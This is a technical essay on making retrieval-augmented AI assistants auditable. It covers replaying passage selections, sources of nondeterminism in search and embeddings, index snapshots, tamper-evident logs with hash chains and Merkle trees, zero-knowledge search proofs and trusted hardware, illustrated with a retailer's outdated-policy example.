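Urmian and colleagues, who work on recommendation, reproduce a selection exactly by confining all randomness to the step that produces the scores. The same candidates, scores, similarities, settings and tie-breaking rule then always give the same list. Choosing 10 items from 100 needs at most 1,000 similarity lookups, fewer than the 4,950 possible pairs, so logging the similarities takes little space.

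If the replay matches the recorded choice, the recorded rules and scores are enough to produce that choice, so no hidden exception is needed to explain it. But the scores could still be false. If somebody had invented scores that led to B, A and C, the replay would still match.

If the replay's result differs from the recorded selection, the record is wrong or incomplete, or the auditor is using a different version of the program. The cause may be harmless. For example, if the log had rounded scores to one decimal, A and B would tie at 0.9, and the replay might put A first.

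### Running the whole search again

A full rerun needs the index snapshot, models and software identified in the trace, the same queries and settings, and often the same kind of hardware. If the new scores match the logged ones, the system does compute those scores from these passages. Invented scores would be very unlikely to match. A match doesn't prove when the record was made, since anyone with the same system could have produced it later.

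A mismatch between the rerun and the log could mean that somebody falsified the log, but it could also mean that the retailer added documents, a provider updated its model, or another processor rounded the numbers differently. The auditor therefore needs to know how much the results vary when nobody has falsified the log.

*On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measures how reproducible retrieval is, using a test framework called ReproRAG. The tests used questions and passages from MS MARCO, a standard search dataset, and changed one part of the retrieval at a time.

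When each type of index was built five times from the same stored embeddings, with a fixed seed (the starting value for a program's random choices), all five builds returned the same passages in the same order. This was true even of HNSW, an approximate search method. Running the search on a graphics processor (GPU) or dividing the collection among four machines did not change the results. Approximate search may miss close passages, but under these conditions it missed the same ones every time.

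**New documents.** One experiment ran 100 queries on an index of about 7,920 documents, then repeated them after adding about 1,980 more. On average, 79% to 81% of the original top 50 documents stayed in the top 50, depending on the type of index. Those that stayed kept their relative order.

Exact search would give about the same result. The original documents make up 7,920 of the final 9,900, or 80%. If the new documents resembled the old ones, they would take about 10 of the top 50 places and leave 40 of the original documents. Chance alone would spread the results for individual queries from roughly 66% to 94%, and the observed range for HNSW was 64% to 92%. The remaining documents would keep their order because a document's distance from the query doesn't depend on the other documents. Wang, Zhao and colleagues don't make this argument, but the arithmetic suggests that the new documents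 caused the displacement, not instability in the indexes. BM25 differs because new documents change its word weights, which can reorder the old ones.

Three embedding models searched the same 5,000 documents with exact search. Any two shared only 43% to 54% of their top 50 results, and they often ranked the shared documents differently. A rerun that uses a different embedding model from the original is therefore nearly useless for checking the log.

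**Numerical precision.** Repeated runs in the same number format gave identical embeddings. Switching from 32-bit numbers to a common 16-bit format moved the embeddings by a distance of about 0.0006, and switching to BF16, a coarser 16-bit format, moved them by 0.006. If all embeddings have length 1, a passage's cosine similarity to the query changes by at most this distance when only the passage's embedding moves, and by at most about twice this distance when the query's embedding moves too. Changes this small can reorder two passages only if their scores are nearly equal.

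### When the index or the hardware changes

Few operators rebuild an index under controlled conditions. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, Suzuki (2026) indexed 4,977 passages about blood glucose meters, rebuilt the index in several ways and ran 33 queries each time. The table shows how many queries returned the same six passages in the same order as the original index.

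| Change | hnswlib (HNSW) | Elasticsearch vector search | Elasticsearch BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical rebuild | 33 | 30 | 33 |
| Passages added in reverse order | 5 | 26 | 33 |
| Passages added in parallel | 24–29 | 27–30 | 33 |
| Material added, then deleted | 33 | 30 | 32 |
| Index split into three parts | – | 27 | 3 |

HNSW links each new embedding to ones already in the graph, so the links depend on the order in which embeddings are added. BM25 has no such graph, but Elasticsearch keeps deleted documents in its files for a while, and they still affect the word weights. After the deletion, the BM25 scores changed for all 33 queries, but the result changed for only one. Splitting the index probably had such a large effect because each part calculates its own word weights.

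Most of the variation in hnswlib came from its default search setting, which explores only ten candidates. When Suzuki raised that number to 100 or more, every rebuild gave the original results for all 33 queries and found all the true neighbours. A larger collection would probably need a higher setting.

*ContextNest* reports a more alarming figure, with HNSW results varying for 40 of 50 queries over 20 repeats while BM25 results never changed. This figure is best read as an extreme case because the test shuffled the documents between rebuilds, explored only four candidates per search, and used 1,060 documents made from ten templates, so many passages were near-copies. The company behind *ContextNest* also sells software that builds on it.

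The effect of insertion order also depends on the data. *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo*, a 2026 paper on search software, compared adding embeddings in file order and in random order. Random order raised accuracy by an average of 1.98 percentage points on one dataset and by only 0.12 on another, whose file order had no pattern.

An unchanged index can still give different results if it is stored on disk, because the order in which data arrives can affect which candidates the program skips. *RaBitQ-SSD* (2026) ran the same 10,000 queries eight times. One version of its search returned different top 100 lists for only four queries, while another returned the same list every time for only 36% of them, though the first 40 places almost never changed. An auditor should therefore expect such differences mainly near the cutoff.

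Hardware matters because computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A neural network adds up thousands of numbers, and the order can depend on the type of GPU and on how many other texts the server is processing. When Suzuki computed embeddings on a standard server, the server's load changed the embeddings of at least 332 of 337 documents. Wang, Zhao and colleagues didn't see this effect, probably because they didn't vary the load.

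Suzuki also built a pipeline to avoid all these problems. It embeds one text at a time, compares the query with every passage about the relevant device, and stores a hash of each stage's output. The pipeline made 776 selections, and every hash stayed the same after restarts, under heavier load, with the documents in a different order, and on another machine with the same GPU model. But 126 selections changed on a different GPU model, partly because the software read some scanned pages differently. Two machines with that second model produced identical results, so the trace should record the GPU model. Suzuki works for the company that sells the pipeline, and nobody outside the company has reproduced the results.

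### Hosted embedding models and rerankers

Wang, Zhao and colleagues ran their models on computers they controlled. Many companies send texts to a provider's embedding service, where they can't see or control the hardware and software. There is little evidence on how much these services' results vary. In *Embedding Model Determinism, big difference*, an undated discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reports embedding the same sentence twice and getting a cosine of only 0.968 between the results in about a quarter of attempts. Someone replied that the user's code was at fault, but the user corrected for the supposed mistake and still got 0.968. Another user compared a different pair of texts 100 times, and the scores varied by only 0.0001. An auditor can avoid this problem by using the query's embedding from the trace, if the trace contains it.

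Wang, Zhao and colleagues didn't test language-model rerankers either, but *Retrieval, Scoring, and Decoding Shape Performance and Stability in LLM-based Conversational Recommendation* (2026) did, running them 20 times per prompt at several temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a language model picks each token, and at zero it should always pick the likeliest one. The reranked lists differed more at higher temperatures, but their average quality stayed about the same, so an operator who monitors only average quality wouldn't notice the instability.

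Setting the temperature to zero reduces variation between runs but doesn't eliminate it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested language models as judges of answers and found that this setting reduced the rate at which repeated judgments flipped from 13.3% to 2.8% for one model and from 13.9% to 7.9% for another. A reranker that compares passages in pairs makes similar judgments, so its choices may also vary between runs.

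Newer services may not allow a temperature of zero. Suzuki tested seven commercial models, each through two providers' interfaces, by repeatedly asking whether documents met a requirement. Eight of the fourteen combinations rejected the setting, and another four ignored it. Twelve of the fourteen changed at least one verdict over two days. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts all day but changed one or two of the 70 overnight, though the model's name stayed the same. A name and a date therefore don't fully identify a hosted model.

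Running an open model on one's own server can make a recorded selection reproducible. One setting makes each result independent of the other requests. With it on, Gemma 4 31B gave the same output every time a prompt was repeated, even with eight requests at once. Without it, the output varied for 58 of 70 prompts. The setting made the run take 18% longer.

### Live web search

Replay is hardest when the assistant searches the live web, because the operator controls neither the collection nor the search engine. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, ran 80 questions 20 times each in two versions of ChatGPT. On average, about 30% of the pages found in either of two runs were found in both. Two lists of ten pages with this overlap would share four or five pages. More than 40% of the pages appeared in only one of the 20 runs. They had also planned to test two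 other versions in full, but OpenAI withdrew them before the runs were finished.

Part of the variation comes from the system rewriting the user's prompt into a search query. Neither version searched for the user's exact words in the runs where Jiang and colleagues could see the query. *Ask Again* (2026) repeated 400 prompts, and ChatGPT used the same search query in every repeat for only two of them, compared with 298 for Perplexity. The log therefore needs to include the rewritten query, but that isn't enough to reproduce the selection, because two ChatGPT runs that used the same query still cited different sets of websites in about 64% of cases.

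Results vary even more on longer research tasks. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026), a research agent received the same prompt ten times. A typical report cited 79 pages, but a typical pair of reports shared only one or two cited pages.

A search of a single website can also be unstable. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, sent 10,000 questions to Reddit Answers, which summarises discussions on Reddit, and repeated them twice, about five hours apart. For questions based on posts in large communities, 41.8% of pairs of runs used exactly the same posts, compared with 24.6% for small communities. In the large-community test, the answers were nearly identical in 89.6% of pairs that used the same posts, but only once in 8,657 pairs that used different posts. Most of the variation therefore seems to come from retrieval,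 not from the model that writes the answer. Some of it may reflect new posts and votes.

With this much normal variation, a web search that returns different results when rerun is almost no evidence against the log. The operator has to save the results and the page text at the time of the search so that the auditor can recompute the later choices. *ContextNest* specifies a store for this, with the source, time and hash of each fetched result. It gives the example of an auditor who examines an agent's action six months later. But the store deletes its copies after 30 days by default, so this auditor would find only a hash unless somebody had marked the copy for keeping or chosen a longer period.

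### Keeping an index snapshot

For a company's own collection, the equivalent is an index snapshot, a fixed and identified version of the collection and its search structure. Without one, the auditor may search a different index from the one used for the customer's question, even if the documents are the same. *NAVIS* (2026) tested databases while other programs were adding data. One of them, FreshDiskANN, collects new entries in a buffer and merges them into the main index in batches. The share of true neighbours it found varied between 93% and 97%, falling before each merge and recovering afterwards.

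Many databases already make snapshots, but only so that searches can continue during updates. In *InSituANN* (2026), each group of queries uses one consistent version of the main index, the recent additions and a list of deletions. A snapshot's identifier should cover all three. *TigerVector* (2025) describes a database that deletes the old index once every running operation can use the new one, and the system in *Decoupling Vector Data and Index Storage for Space Efficiency* (2026) also releases old data after switching to the new version. An operator who wants to replay a search months later has to override this clean-up.

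The storage required depends on how the operator keeps the versions. A million embeddings of 384 numbers take about 1.5 gigabytes. Daily copies for six months would take about 280 gigabytes. If 1% of the passages change each day, one full copy and a log of the changes would take less than 5 gigabytes. The text and the search structure need additional space, but the operator can store them in the same way.

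The change log saves space but requires a rebuild before each replay. In *As We May Search* (2026), building an HNSW index for a million documents from stored embeddings took 3.2 minutes on a laptop-class processor. Starting from the text took roughly 45 minutes, because the program had to compute the embeddings first. The rebuilt index may also differ from the original, so the operator should log the insertion order, the seed and the number of parallel threads, or save the index files for periods likely to matter. Elasticsearch's vector search changed three of Suzuki's 33 results even after an identical rebuild, so reproducing a selection from such a system requires the saved files.

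The snapshot is of little use without the software that searched it. The operator should pin the versions of the embedding model, reranker and search program so that they don't update automatically, and archive copies where the licence allows it. The operator can't do this for a hosted model, which the provider may retire at a few months' notice. Even with a full archive, the hardware eventually becomes unavailable. Suzuki points out that manufacturers must keep medical-device records for at least ten years, probably longer than a particular GPU model will be available. Once the hardware is gone, the auditor has only the stored outputs. The auditor also has to trust that nobody has altered the snapshot, unless the operator published a commitment to it at the time.

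### Which selections a small change could flip

If a rerun gives slightly different scores, the margins in the trace show whether the difference could have affected the choice. In the laptop example, the gap of 0.01 between E (0.64) and C (0.63) does not affect the choice when the budget is 1,300 tokens.

With a budget of 1,600 tokens, the order of E and C would determine what the model receives. If E stays ahead, the program packs B, A and E, which fill the budget exactly. If C moves ahead, the program packs C, E no longer fits, and D takes some of the remaining space. The model then receives B, A, C and D, including the outdated policy. A fall of 0.006 in E's score and an equal rise in C's would be enough to put C ahead.

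Under the half-margin rule of Urmian and colleagues, the selection can't change if every score moves by less than 0.005. A larger movement may still leave the selection unchanged. For example, E stays ahead if both scores rise by 0.02. The auditor therefore has to look more closely when any score moves by 0.005 or more.

To apply the rule, the retailer needs to know how much its own reranker's scores vary. It could rescore the passages from a thousand logged requests under normal load and note the largest change. If this is 0.002, ordinary variation probably doesn't explain a replay in which C overtakes E, and the auditor should look for a changed model or an altered log. If it is 0.008, the same result is no evidence of tampering. The retailer can't use published figures for embeddings, because cosines and reranker scores are on different scales.

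Rounding can hide how close a decision was. If the reranker reports two decimals, E's true score could be anywhere from 0.635 to 0.645 and C's from 0.625 to 0.635, so the real gap could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.02. Coarser scores also produce more exact ties. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (2025) warns against breaking ties by storage order, because in one test collection the relevant passages happened to come first, which inflated the results. Rebuilding the index can also change the storage order, so a replay might break a tie differently. Suzuki's pipeline breaks ties by document identifier and then by the passage's position in the document, neither of which depends on how the index was built.

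Close choices are common in long lists. In tests by Urmian and colleagues with 100 candidates, the median of the smallest margins was about 0.0007 on one dataset and 0.0003 on another. But many close choices affect only the order of two passages that the model receives either way, as with A and B. The auditor should therefore separately calculate how far the scores would have to move before the model received a different set of passages.

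The operator can also use margins to decide which results to recompute. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) measures this approach for text classifiers, recomputing a result only when its margin is small. The retailer could rerun close selections one at a time under fixed settings before calling the model, and log the new scores as the official ones. Most requests would then need no extra computation, and the selections most likely to change between runs would be the easiest to reproduce.

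## Showing that the record is true

Suppose the retailer wants to hide that its assistant gave the model an outdated policy. Somebody edits the log, changing C's reranker score from 0.63 to 0.13 and the selected passages from B, A and C to B, A and D. A replay from the logged scores would still match the recorded selection, because the packing program would now take B and A, skip E, add D and have too little room left for C.

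The retailer could also have hidden the same fact by never writing the entry, or by writing the false score from the start. An auditor can detect an altered or deleted entry by comparing the log with something fixed earlier. An entry that was never written leaves nothing to compare, so the auditor needs a second record of the same event. An entry that was false when written passes every check on the log itself, so the auditor has to test it against the search it describes.

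### Chaining the entries

Suppose the assistant's log has three entries for the laptop question:

1. Fusion kept A, C, B, E and D, and dropped F.
2. The reranker scored B 0.91, A 0.88, E 0.64, C 0.63 and D 0.20.
3. Packing selected B, A and C.

A hash chain makes each entry's hash depend on all the entries before it. Writing H for the hash function, the program computes

h₁ = H(starting value, entry 1)
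h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2)
h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3)

and stores each hash with its entry. An auditor later recomputes all three. If somebody has changed C's score in entry 2, the result no longer matches the stored h₂. Replacing h₂ as well doesn't help, because h₃ depends on it. Removing entry 2 or swapping it with another entry also breaks the chain.

A chain that only the retailer holds still has two weaknesses. If somebody deletes entry 3, the newest, the first two entries still form a valid chain. Somebody who controls the whole log can also change entry 2 and quickly recompute every later hash. But the forger can't make the new chain end in the old h₃, so anyone outside the company who kept a copy of h₃ can detect both kinds of forgery.

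*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes an open-source Python library that keeps such a chain. It records six types of event: a source document, a retrieval, a data transformation, a model output, a decision and a human sign-off. Each event links to the ones it depends on, so a reviewer can trace a conclusion back to the source documents. For a retrieval, the library stores a hash of each passage. Nakrani doesn't mention scores or rejected candidates, so the retailer would have to add them.

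Recording an event took 22.4 microseconds, compared with 0.24 for adding it to an ordinary list. With three entries per request and a million requests a day, the chain would take about 67 seconds of processor time daily. Checking a chain of 100,000 events took 1.2 seconds.

Nakrani then tampered with 2,000 chains by editing, reordering, deleting or inserting an event, with 500 chains for each type of tampering, and the library detected every case. This result follows from the mathematics, as Nakrani points out, so the test mainly shows that the code has no obvious bugs. The 500 deletions presumably never removed the newest event, since the check as described would miss that. The library also has no defence against a forger who recomputes the whole chain, a problem Nakrani leaves to future work.

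*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a broader log that covers a model's whole life, from training data to incidents in use. The architecture has three layers. In the capture layer, small programs report technical events such as a deployment or a changed setting, and people enter approvals, waivers and formal statements. The storage layer adds these records to a hash chain. The third layer lets auditors check the chain, filter it and reconstruct a timeline.

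Such a log would complement the selection trace, which shows that C was in the index on the day of the laptop question. The broader log could show who approved that version of the index and whether anybody had granted an exception for outdated documents. The demonstration software by Ojewale and colleagues is less detailed about single requests, storing hashes of the request and response and some timings, but no candidates.

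Without an outside copy, replaying the chain can't confirm that nobody has truncated the log, because someone could delete the newest entries and the rest would still pass the check. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying does confirm this, though they recommend outside timestamping for stronger protection, and a digital signature from each organisation that writes to the log. A search company that won't share its log could give the retailer a signed reference to one entry, with a few harmless details such as the index version. The retailer couldn't change that reference without invalidating the signature.

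### Merkle trees and outside copies

A hash chain is awkward when an auditor needs to check only one customer's entry. To connect that entry to a hash published at the end of the day, the auditor has to process everything the program logged in between. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining the hashes in pairs. For the three laptop entries, the program first hashes each entry separately to get a, b and c. It then computes

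p = H(a, b)
q = H(c, c)
root = H(p, q)

The third entry has no partner, so the program pairs c with itself. To prove that entry 2 is in the tree, the retailer gives the auditor entry 2 and the hashes a and q. The auditor hashes entry 2 to get b, combines a with b to get p, and combines p with q to get the root. If this matches the root published earlier, the entry was in the tree with exactly this content. The auditor never reads entries 1 and 3. With a million entries, the proof needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

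Changing, removing or swapping entries changes the root. The one exception is that a log with entry 3 written twice would have the same root as this one, so the entries also need sequence numbers.

If only the retailer holds the root, the retailer can replace it, just as it could replace the last hash of a chain. The retailer could also keep two logs, one with C for the regulator and one with D for the customer, each with a valid chain and a valid tree. Neither reader could detect this alone. The usual remedy is anchoring, or placing the root where the retailer can't change it. Storing the roots with an independent witness also works, provided everybody consults the same witness.

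*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines these methods to record the actions of AI agents. The program chains the events, builds a tree for each batch and hashes each new root together with the previous published value. It publishes the result on a public blockchain, a database that many independent computers copy so that no single operator can rewrite it. Because each published value depends on the one before, a missing batch leaves a visible gap. In tests on artificial workloads, the system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and double log, with no false alarms.

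Recording added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 cost $2.30, or about a quarter of a cent per batch. Only the root goes on the blockchain, so larger batches shouldn't cost more to anchor. At that price, the retailer could anchor its log once a minute for about $3.30 a day.

A blockchain is often unnecessary. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. A timestamping service or a public append-only log may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain if the parties can agree on one in advance. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a blockchain for disputes between parties who never agreed on anybody to trust. The retailer and a future customer are in that position, but a regulator could solve the problem by naming a timestamping service.

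Anchoring doesn't protect entries that the program hasn't anchored yet. If the program anchors once a minute, somebody who takes over the retailer's server can falsify up to a minute of entries. The retailer also has to keep the entries, because the root doesn't contain them.

| What the retailer does | Only the retailer holds the hashes | An outsider also holds the latest hash |
|---|---|---|
| Changes an old entry but not the hashes | Detectable | Detectable |
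| Changes an old entry and recomputes all later hashes | Not detectable | Detectable |
| Deletes the newest entries | Not detectable | Detectable if already anchored |
| Shows different logs to different people | Not detectable by either alone | Detectable if both use the same outside copy |
| Never writes an entry | Not detectable | Not detectable |
| Writes a false entry | Not detectable | Not detectable |

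### Entries that were missing or false from the start

The last two rows describe a limit of the whole approach. Anchoring a hash shows that a record existed by a certain time and hasn't changed since. It doesn't show that the record is true or that the program captured every event, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes.

To check for omissions, an auditor needs a record that somebody else writes. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the example of a firm whose AI agent sends emails. The agent keeps its own log, but every external email must pass through a mail gateway, which keeps a separate one. The auditor compares the two logs, looking for deliveries that the agent didn't log and for logged emails that the gateway never delivered.

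The retailer's equivalent might be the bill from its model provider. If the bill lists 10,000 calls and the log has selection traces for 9,990, ten traces are missing. The provider's request identifiers would show which ones. This comparison can't reveal a call that appears in neither record, such as one to a different provider, and it doesn't test whether the 9,990 traces are accurate.

Anchoring makes false entries less attractive. The retailer usually learns that a selection was embarrassing only when a customer complains. If the program anchors the entry within a minute, the retailer has to falsify it before knowing whether anyone will ask about it. The retailer could still falsify entries systematically, for instance with a program that always logs an expired policy under the current policy's identifier.

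The auditor could test the scores by rerunning the search, but this requires access to the collection. A company that sells access to a legal database won't hand over all its documents to settle one complaint. Cryptographers have therefore developed ways for a provider to prove that a result came from the stated search.

### Search results that a client can check

The simplest method uses a Merkle tree over the search index. *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that builds an index, signs the root of its tree and pays a cloud provider to run the searches. The provider might cut searches short to save money, so it has to return every embedding that the search examined, together with that embedding's links and the hashes needed to reach the signed root. The client checks the hashes and repeats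 the search on this small part of the index. If the client gets the same result without needing an embedding that the provider left out, the search was correct.

In a small example with 12 embeddings, the search examines seven, and the client needs only four additional hashes. Real searches examine far more. For a million embeddings of 3,072 numbers each, one response took up 78 megabytes, 93% of it embeddings.

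Zhou and colleagues' own system replaces the embeddings with short cryptographic values and one combined proof that the distances are correct. On the same collection over a 40-megabit connection, a query took 0.63 seconds, compared with 16.7 seconds for an earlier system. A variant that also uses compressed embeddings to rule out distant candidates returned and checked 400 results in 0.52 seconds over a faster connection. Building the index took 5.5 times as long on average.

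This method assumes the company signing the root is honest. It would protect the retailer against its cloud provider, but not a customer against the retailer, which could build a misleading index and sign it. The client also receives part of the index's structure, which the owner of a valuable collection may not want to reveal.

### Proofs that hide the collection

Two cryptographic tools let a provider prove that it ran the agreed search correctly without revealing the collection. A commitment is a short published value that binds its author to data without revealing the data. The root of a Merkle tree can serve as one, since nobody can feasibly find a second collection with the same root. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. The statement might be that the provider has a collection matching the commitment, and that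 the agreed search on it returns these ten passages.

To make such a proof, the provider expresses the whole computation as equations. Suppose a program outputs x₁ if a hidden value b is 1 and x₀ if it is 0. Two equations express this:

b × (b − 1) = 0
y = (1 − b) × x₀ + b × x₁

The first equation forces b to be 0 or 1, and the second makes the output y the correct choice between x₀ and x₁. The provider finds hidden values that satisfy all the equations, and special software turns them into a short proof. An ordinary program would calculate only the value it needs, but the equations cover both x₀ and x₁, so proofs for any program with many branches take a lot of computation.

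*V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a type of search whose steps are the same for every query. It divides the embeddings into groups, then compresses each embedding by taking its difference from the centre of its group, cutting that difference into segments, and replacing each segment with the most similar one from a small standard set. Every group has the same number of slots. If a group has too many embeddings, the program moves some to other groups, and it fills empty slots with dummies that can never be selected.

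In a small configuration with 8,192 slots, the search has five steps:

1. Compute the distance from the query's embedding to the centre of each of the 256 groups.
2. Choose the 16 nearest groups.
3. For each chosen group, build tables of the distances between the query's segments and the standard segments.
4. Estimate the distance to each of the 512 slots in these groups by adding up entries from the tables.
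5. Return the 64 nearest.

Sorting within the equations would be very slow, so the provider sorts the distances beforehand and proves that the result is right. The proof has to show that the sorted list contains the same values as the original and that no value left out is smaller than the last one returned. To show that the values are the same, the proof subtracts each value in a list from a random number, multiplies the differences, and compares the products of the two lists. With the random number 10, the lists 7, 2, 5 and 2, 5, 7 both give 3 × 8 × 5 = 120, while 2, 5, 8 gives 80. In practice, the random number comes from such a large range that lists with different values almost never give the same product.

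The finished proof shows that the provider has a snapshot matching the published commitment, and that applying the five steps to this snapshot and this query embedding gives exactly the returned list. A provider couldn't produce a valid proof if it had searched fewer groups, used an older snapshot than it said or moved a sponsor's document up the list, but it could still refuse to produce one.

Qiu and colleagues compared their method with a direct version that does the sorting and table lookups inside the equations:

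| | Small: 8,192 slots | Large: 65,536 slots |
|---|---|---|
| Time to prove | 0.79 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Time to prove, direct version | 2.9 seconds | 527 seconds |
| Memory | 11 GiB | 447 GiB |
| Memory, direct version | 13 GiB | 747 GiB |
| Size of the proof | 144 kilobytes | 249 kilobytes |
| Time to check the proof | 8 milliseconds | 11 milliseconds |

The large configuration is small by the standards of search engines, but it was the largest that the direct version could handle on a server with a terabyte of memory. Proving time depends on the search settings as well as the size of the collection. For a million embeddings of 128 numbers each, the new method took between 6 and 29 seconds. With 960 numbers per embedding, it took between 12 seconds and more than four minutes. The provider makes a proof only when somebody challenges a result, so proving doesn't slow ordinary queries.

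The compression also reduces accuracy. Even with the most accurate settings, the search over the million embeddings of 128 numbers ranked the true nearest neighbour first for only half of the queries, though it ranked that neighbour in the top 100 for 96%. A reranker could correct much of this, but the proof doesn't cover rerankers.

### Proving a graph search

HNSW, the usual graph search, is hard to express in equations because both the route through the graph and its length depend on the query. In *Atlas*, Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues (2026) solve this by using the same number of steps and the same candidate list size for every search. They prove that with enough steps, their version returns the same result as ordinary HNSW. They also prepare the index in advance so that the work needed for each proof depends on the length of the route, not the size of the collection.

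This makes proving much faster. To match the best accuracy that V3DB reached on SIFT1M, a standard test set of a million embeddings with 128 numbers each, Atlas needed 0.64 seconds and V3DB needed 29.2. Atlas proved a search of SIFT1M in 0.80 seconds and a search of 100 million such embeddings in 1.98 seconds, and both searches found the true nearest neighbour for more than 90% of queries. The proofs took up 16.5 kilobytes, and checking one took at most 70 milliseconds.

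*zkRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a competing proof system for graph searches that encodes HNSW more directly. Avramov and colleagues report that zkRAG took 51.5 seconds and Atlas took 18.6 on similar processors with one thread each. A zkRAG proof also reveals how many steps the search took at each level of the graph.

For most text search, 0.80 seconds is too optimistic, because text embeddings usually have more than 128 numbers. With 960 numbers, Atlas took 36.7 seconds. In a complete RAG system, it took 13.3 seconds per query at the most accurate setting. Shortening the embeddings to 128 numbers reduced this to 4.3 seconds but lowered answer quality by 3.5 to 6.1 points on a 100-point scale. At 13.3 seconds each, proving a million requests a day would take about 154 servers running continuously. The retailer would do better to prove only disputed searches, which requires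 keeping the index snapshot for as long as disputes can arise.

Fixing the number of steps slightly reduces accuracy. If the limit is high enough for 95% of queries to finish, the other 5% stop early and return the best candidates found so far. On the test sets whose embeddings were already whole numbers, this lowered the share of queries that found the true nearest neighbour by less than one percentage point. The proof is still valid for a search that stopped early, because stopping at the limit is part of the agreed procedure.

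### Trusted hardware

Some processors have a protected area, called an enclave or trusted execution environment, whose contents the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read or change. When the search program starts there, the processor signs a hash of it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for, a process called attestation. An auditor compares this hash with the hash of the published search program. If they match, the operator was running the published program.

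An enclave runs ordinary code, so the search doesn't need fixed steps. In principle, the retailer could also run the fusion, the reranker and the packing in an enclave, which would cover much more of the selection than V3DB or Atlas does.

The auditor has to trust more parties in return. Qiu and colleagues point out that the guarantee depends on the manufacturer, the service that checks the attestations, and the absence of side channels. A side channel is an indirect leak, such as the time a calculation takes, that may let an attacker work out secrets. An attacker who obtains the signing key this way can forge attestations that look genuine.

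The protection must also be in place when the search runs. If a customer complains about a search that ran on an ordinary server, nobody can attest to it afterwards, but the retailer can still make a zero-knowledge proof if it published a commitment at the time and kept the snapshot. Attestation covers the program but not automatically its data, so the program also has to check the snapshot against a published commitment. Otherwise, the operator could give it a different collection.

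| Method | Whom the auditor has to trust | What the auditor receives about the index | When the provider must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues' signed index | The company that built the index | The links of the embeddings examined | During the search |
| V3DB and Atlas | Nobody, for the search itself | Nothing beyond the results | It must commit beforehand but can make the proof later |
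| Enclave | The manufacturer and the attestation service | Nothing, if the enclave works as intended | During the search |

### What the search proofs leave out

In the laptop example, a proof from V3DB or Atlas would cover only the embedding search. It would show that C was the nearest passage in the committed collection, but not that C belonged in that collection.

A commitment binds the retailer to a collection, but the collection can be incomplete or wrong. The retailer could remove A before making the commitment, and every later proof would still be valid. With a graph index, it could leave A in the collection but remove all the links that lead to it. Atlas doesn't check whether the links in the index are sensible. Avramov and colleagues treat this as a separate problem and say that existing techniques can solve it.

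The proof also doesn't show that the snapshot was current. If the retailer replaced its returns policy on Monday and searched Sunday's snapshot on Tuesday, it could still produce a valid proof for Sunday's commitment. Qiu and colleagues leave the application to establish which snapshot is in force, for example with signed announcements or a public log. If the retailer anchors each new commitment, an auditor can check whether the search used the latest one, but must inspect the documents to see whether that snapshot contained the latest policy.

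Both systems start from the query's embedding and don't prove that it was computed from the query. The retailer could embed a different question, perhaps one closer to the wording of the old policy, and still produce a valid proof of the search. The auditor can check the embedding by recomputing it from the logged text if the embedding model is available. Researchers are also developing zero-knowledge proofs for neural networks, which Avramov and colleagues suggest combining with Atlas.

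The same gap affects the reranker, which moved B from fourth place in the embedding search to first. Neither proof shows that the retailer ran this reranker or that B scored 0.91. The proofs also don't cover the word search, the fusion or the packing, so an auditor still has to check all these steps by replay.

Finally, a program could obtain a proved list but put different passages in the final prompt. V3DB lets the operator choose what the search returns for each embedding, so the retailer could have it return the passage's hash. An auditor could then check directly whether the passages in the logged prompt came from the proved list. The retailer writes that prompt log itself, so the strongest evidence would be the model provider's signed hash of the text it received.

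## What an auditor can test with selection traces

An auditor who trusts the retailer's log can use it to test specific claims, such as "the assistant never uses a superseded document," which a single record can refute. "The assistant uses good sources" is too vague to test. The table lists five specific claims.

| Claim | Fields needed | Test | What would defeat the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user was entitled to every passage shown | The user's role at the time, the access rules, each passage's access label, the final prompt | Reapply the rules to every passage in the final prompt | Wrong labels, or restricted text that arrived in a summary |
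| The assistant used no superseded document | Each document's version, hash and dates in force, the date of the question | Check that each version was in force on the relevant date | Missing or wrong dates, or old wording copied into a current document |
| The stated settings applied to every request | Settings, software versions, all candidates with their scores, a list of all requests | Compare the settings with the published ones and recompute each choice | Invented scores, missing requests, or an unlogged step after the selection |
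| The system considered a named document and dropped it at a known stage | Document and passage identifiers, ranks at every stage, reasons for rejection | Find the last stage that any of the document's passages reached | An incomplete list of candidates, or a second identifier for the same document |
| The system favoured no source beyond the published rule | The source of every candidate, all scores, the published rule | Recompute the ranking from the rule, then compare sources over many requests | A preference built into the reranker or the collection |

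If a field is missing, the result should be "unverifiable", as in the Returned-Object Profile, and not a pass.

### Testing the laptop request

Every customer may read the retailer's policies, so the laptop request passes the entitlement test. It also passes the settings test, because the published settings and the logged scores give B, A and C. Suppose E comes from the manufacturer's warranty guide and the manufacturer asks why the assistant ignored it. The record shows that E reached the packing step but was too long for the space left.

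The request fails the test for superseded documents. If the new policy took effect on 1 September and the customer asked on 3 September, C had expired two days before the request, so the claim that the assistant never uses superseded documents is false.

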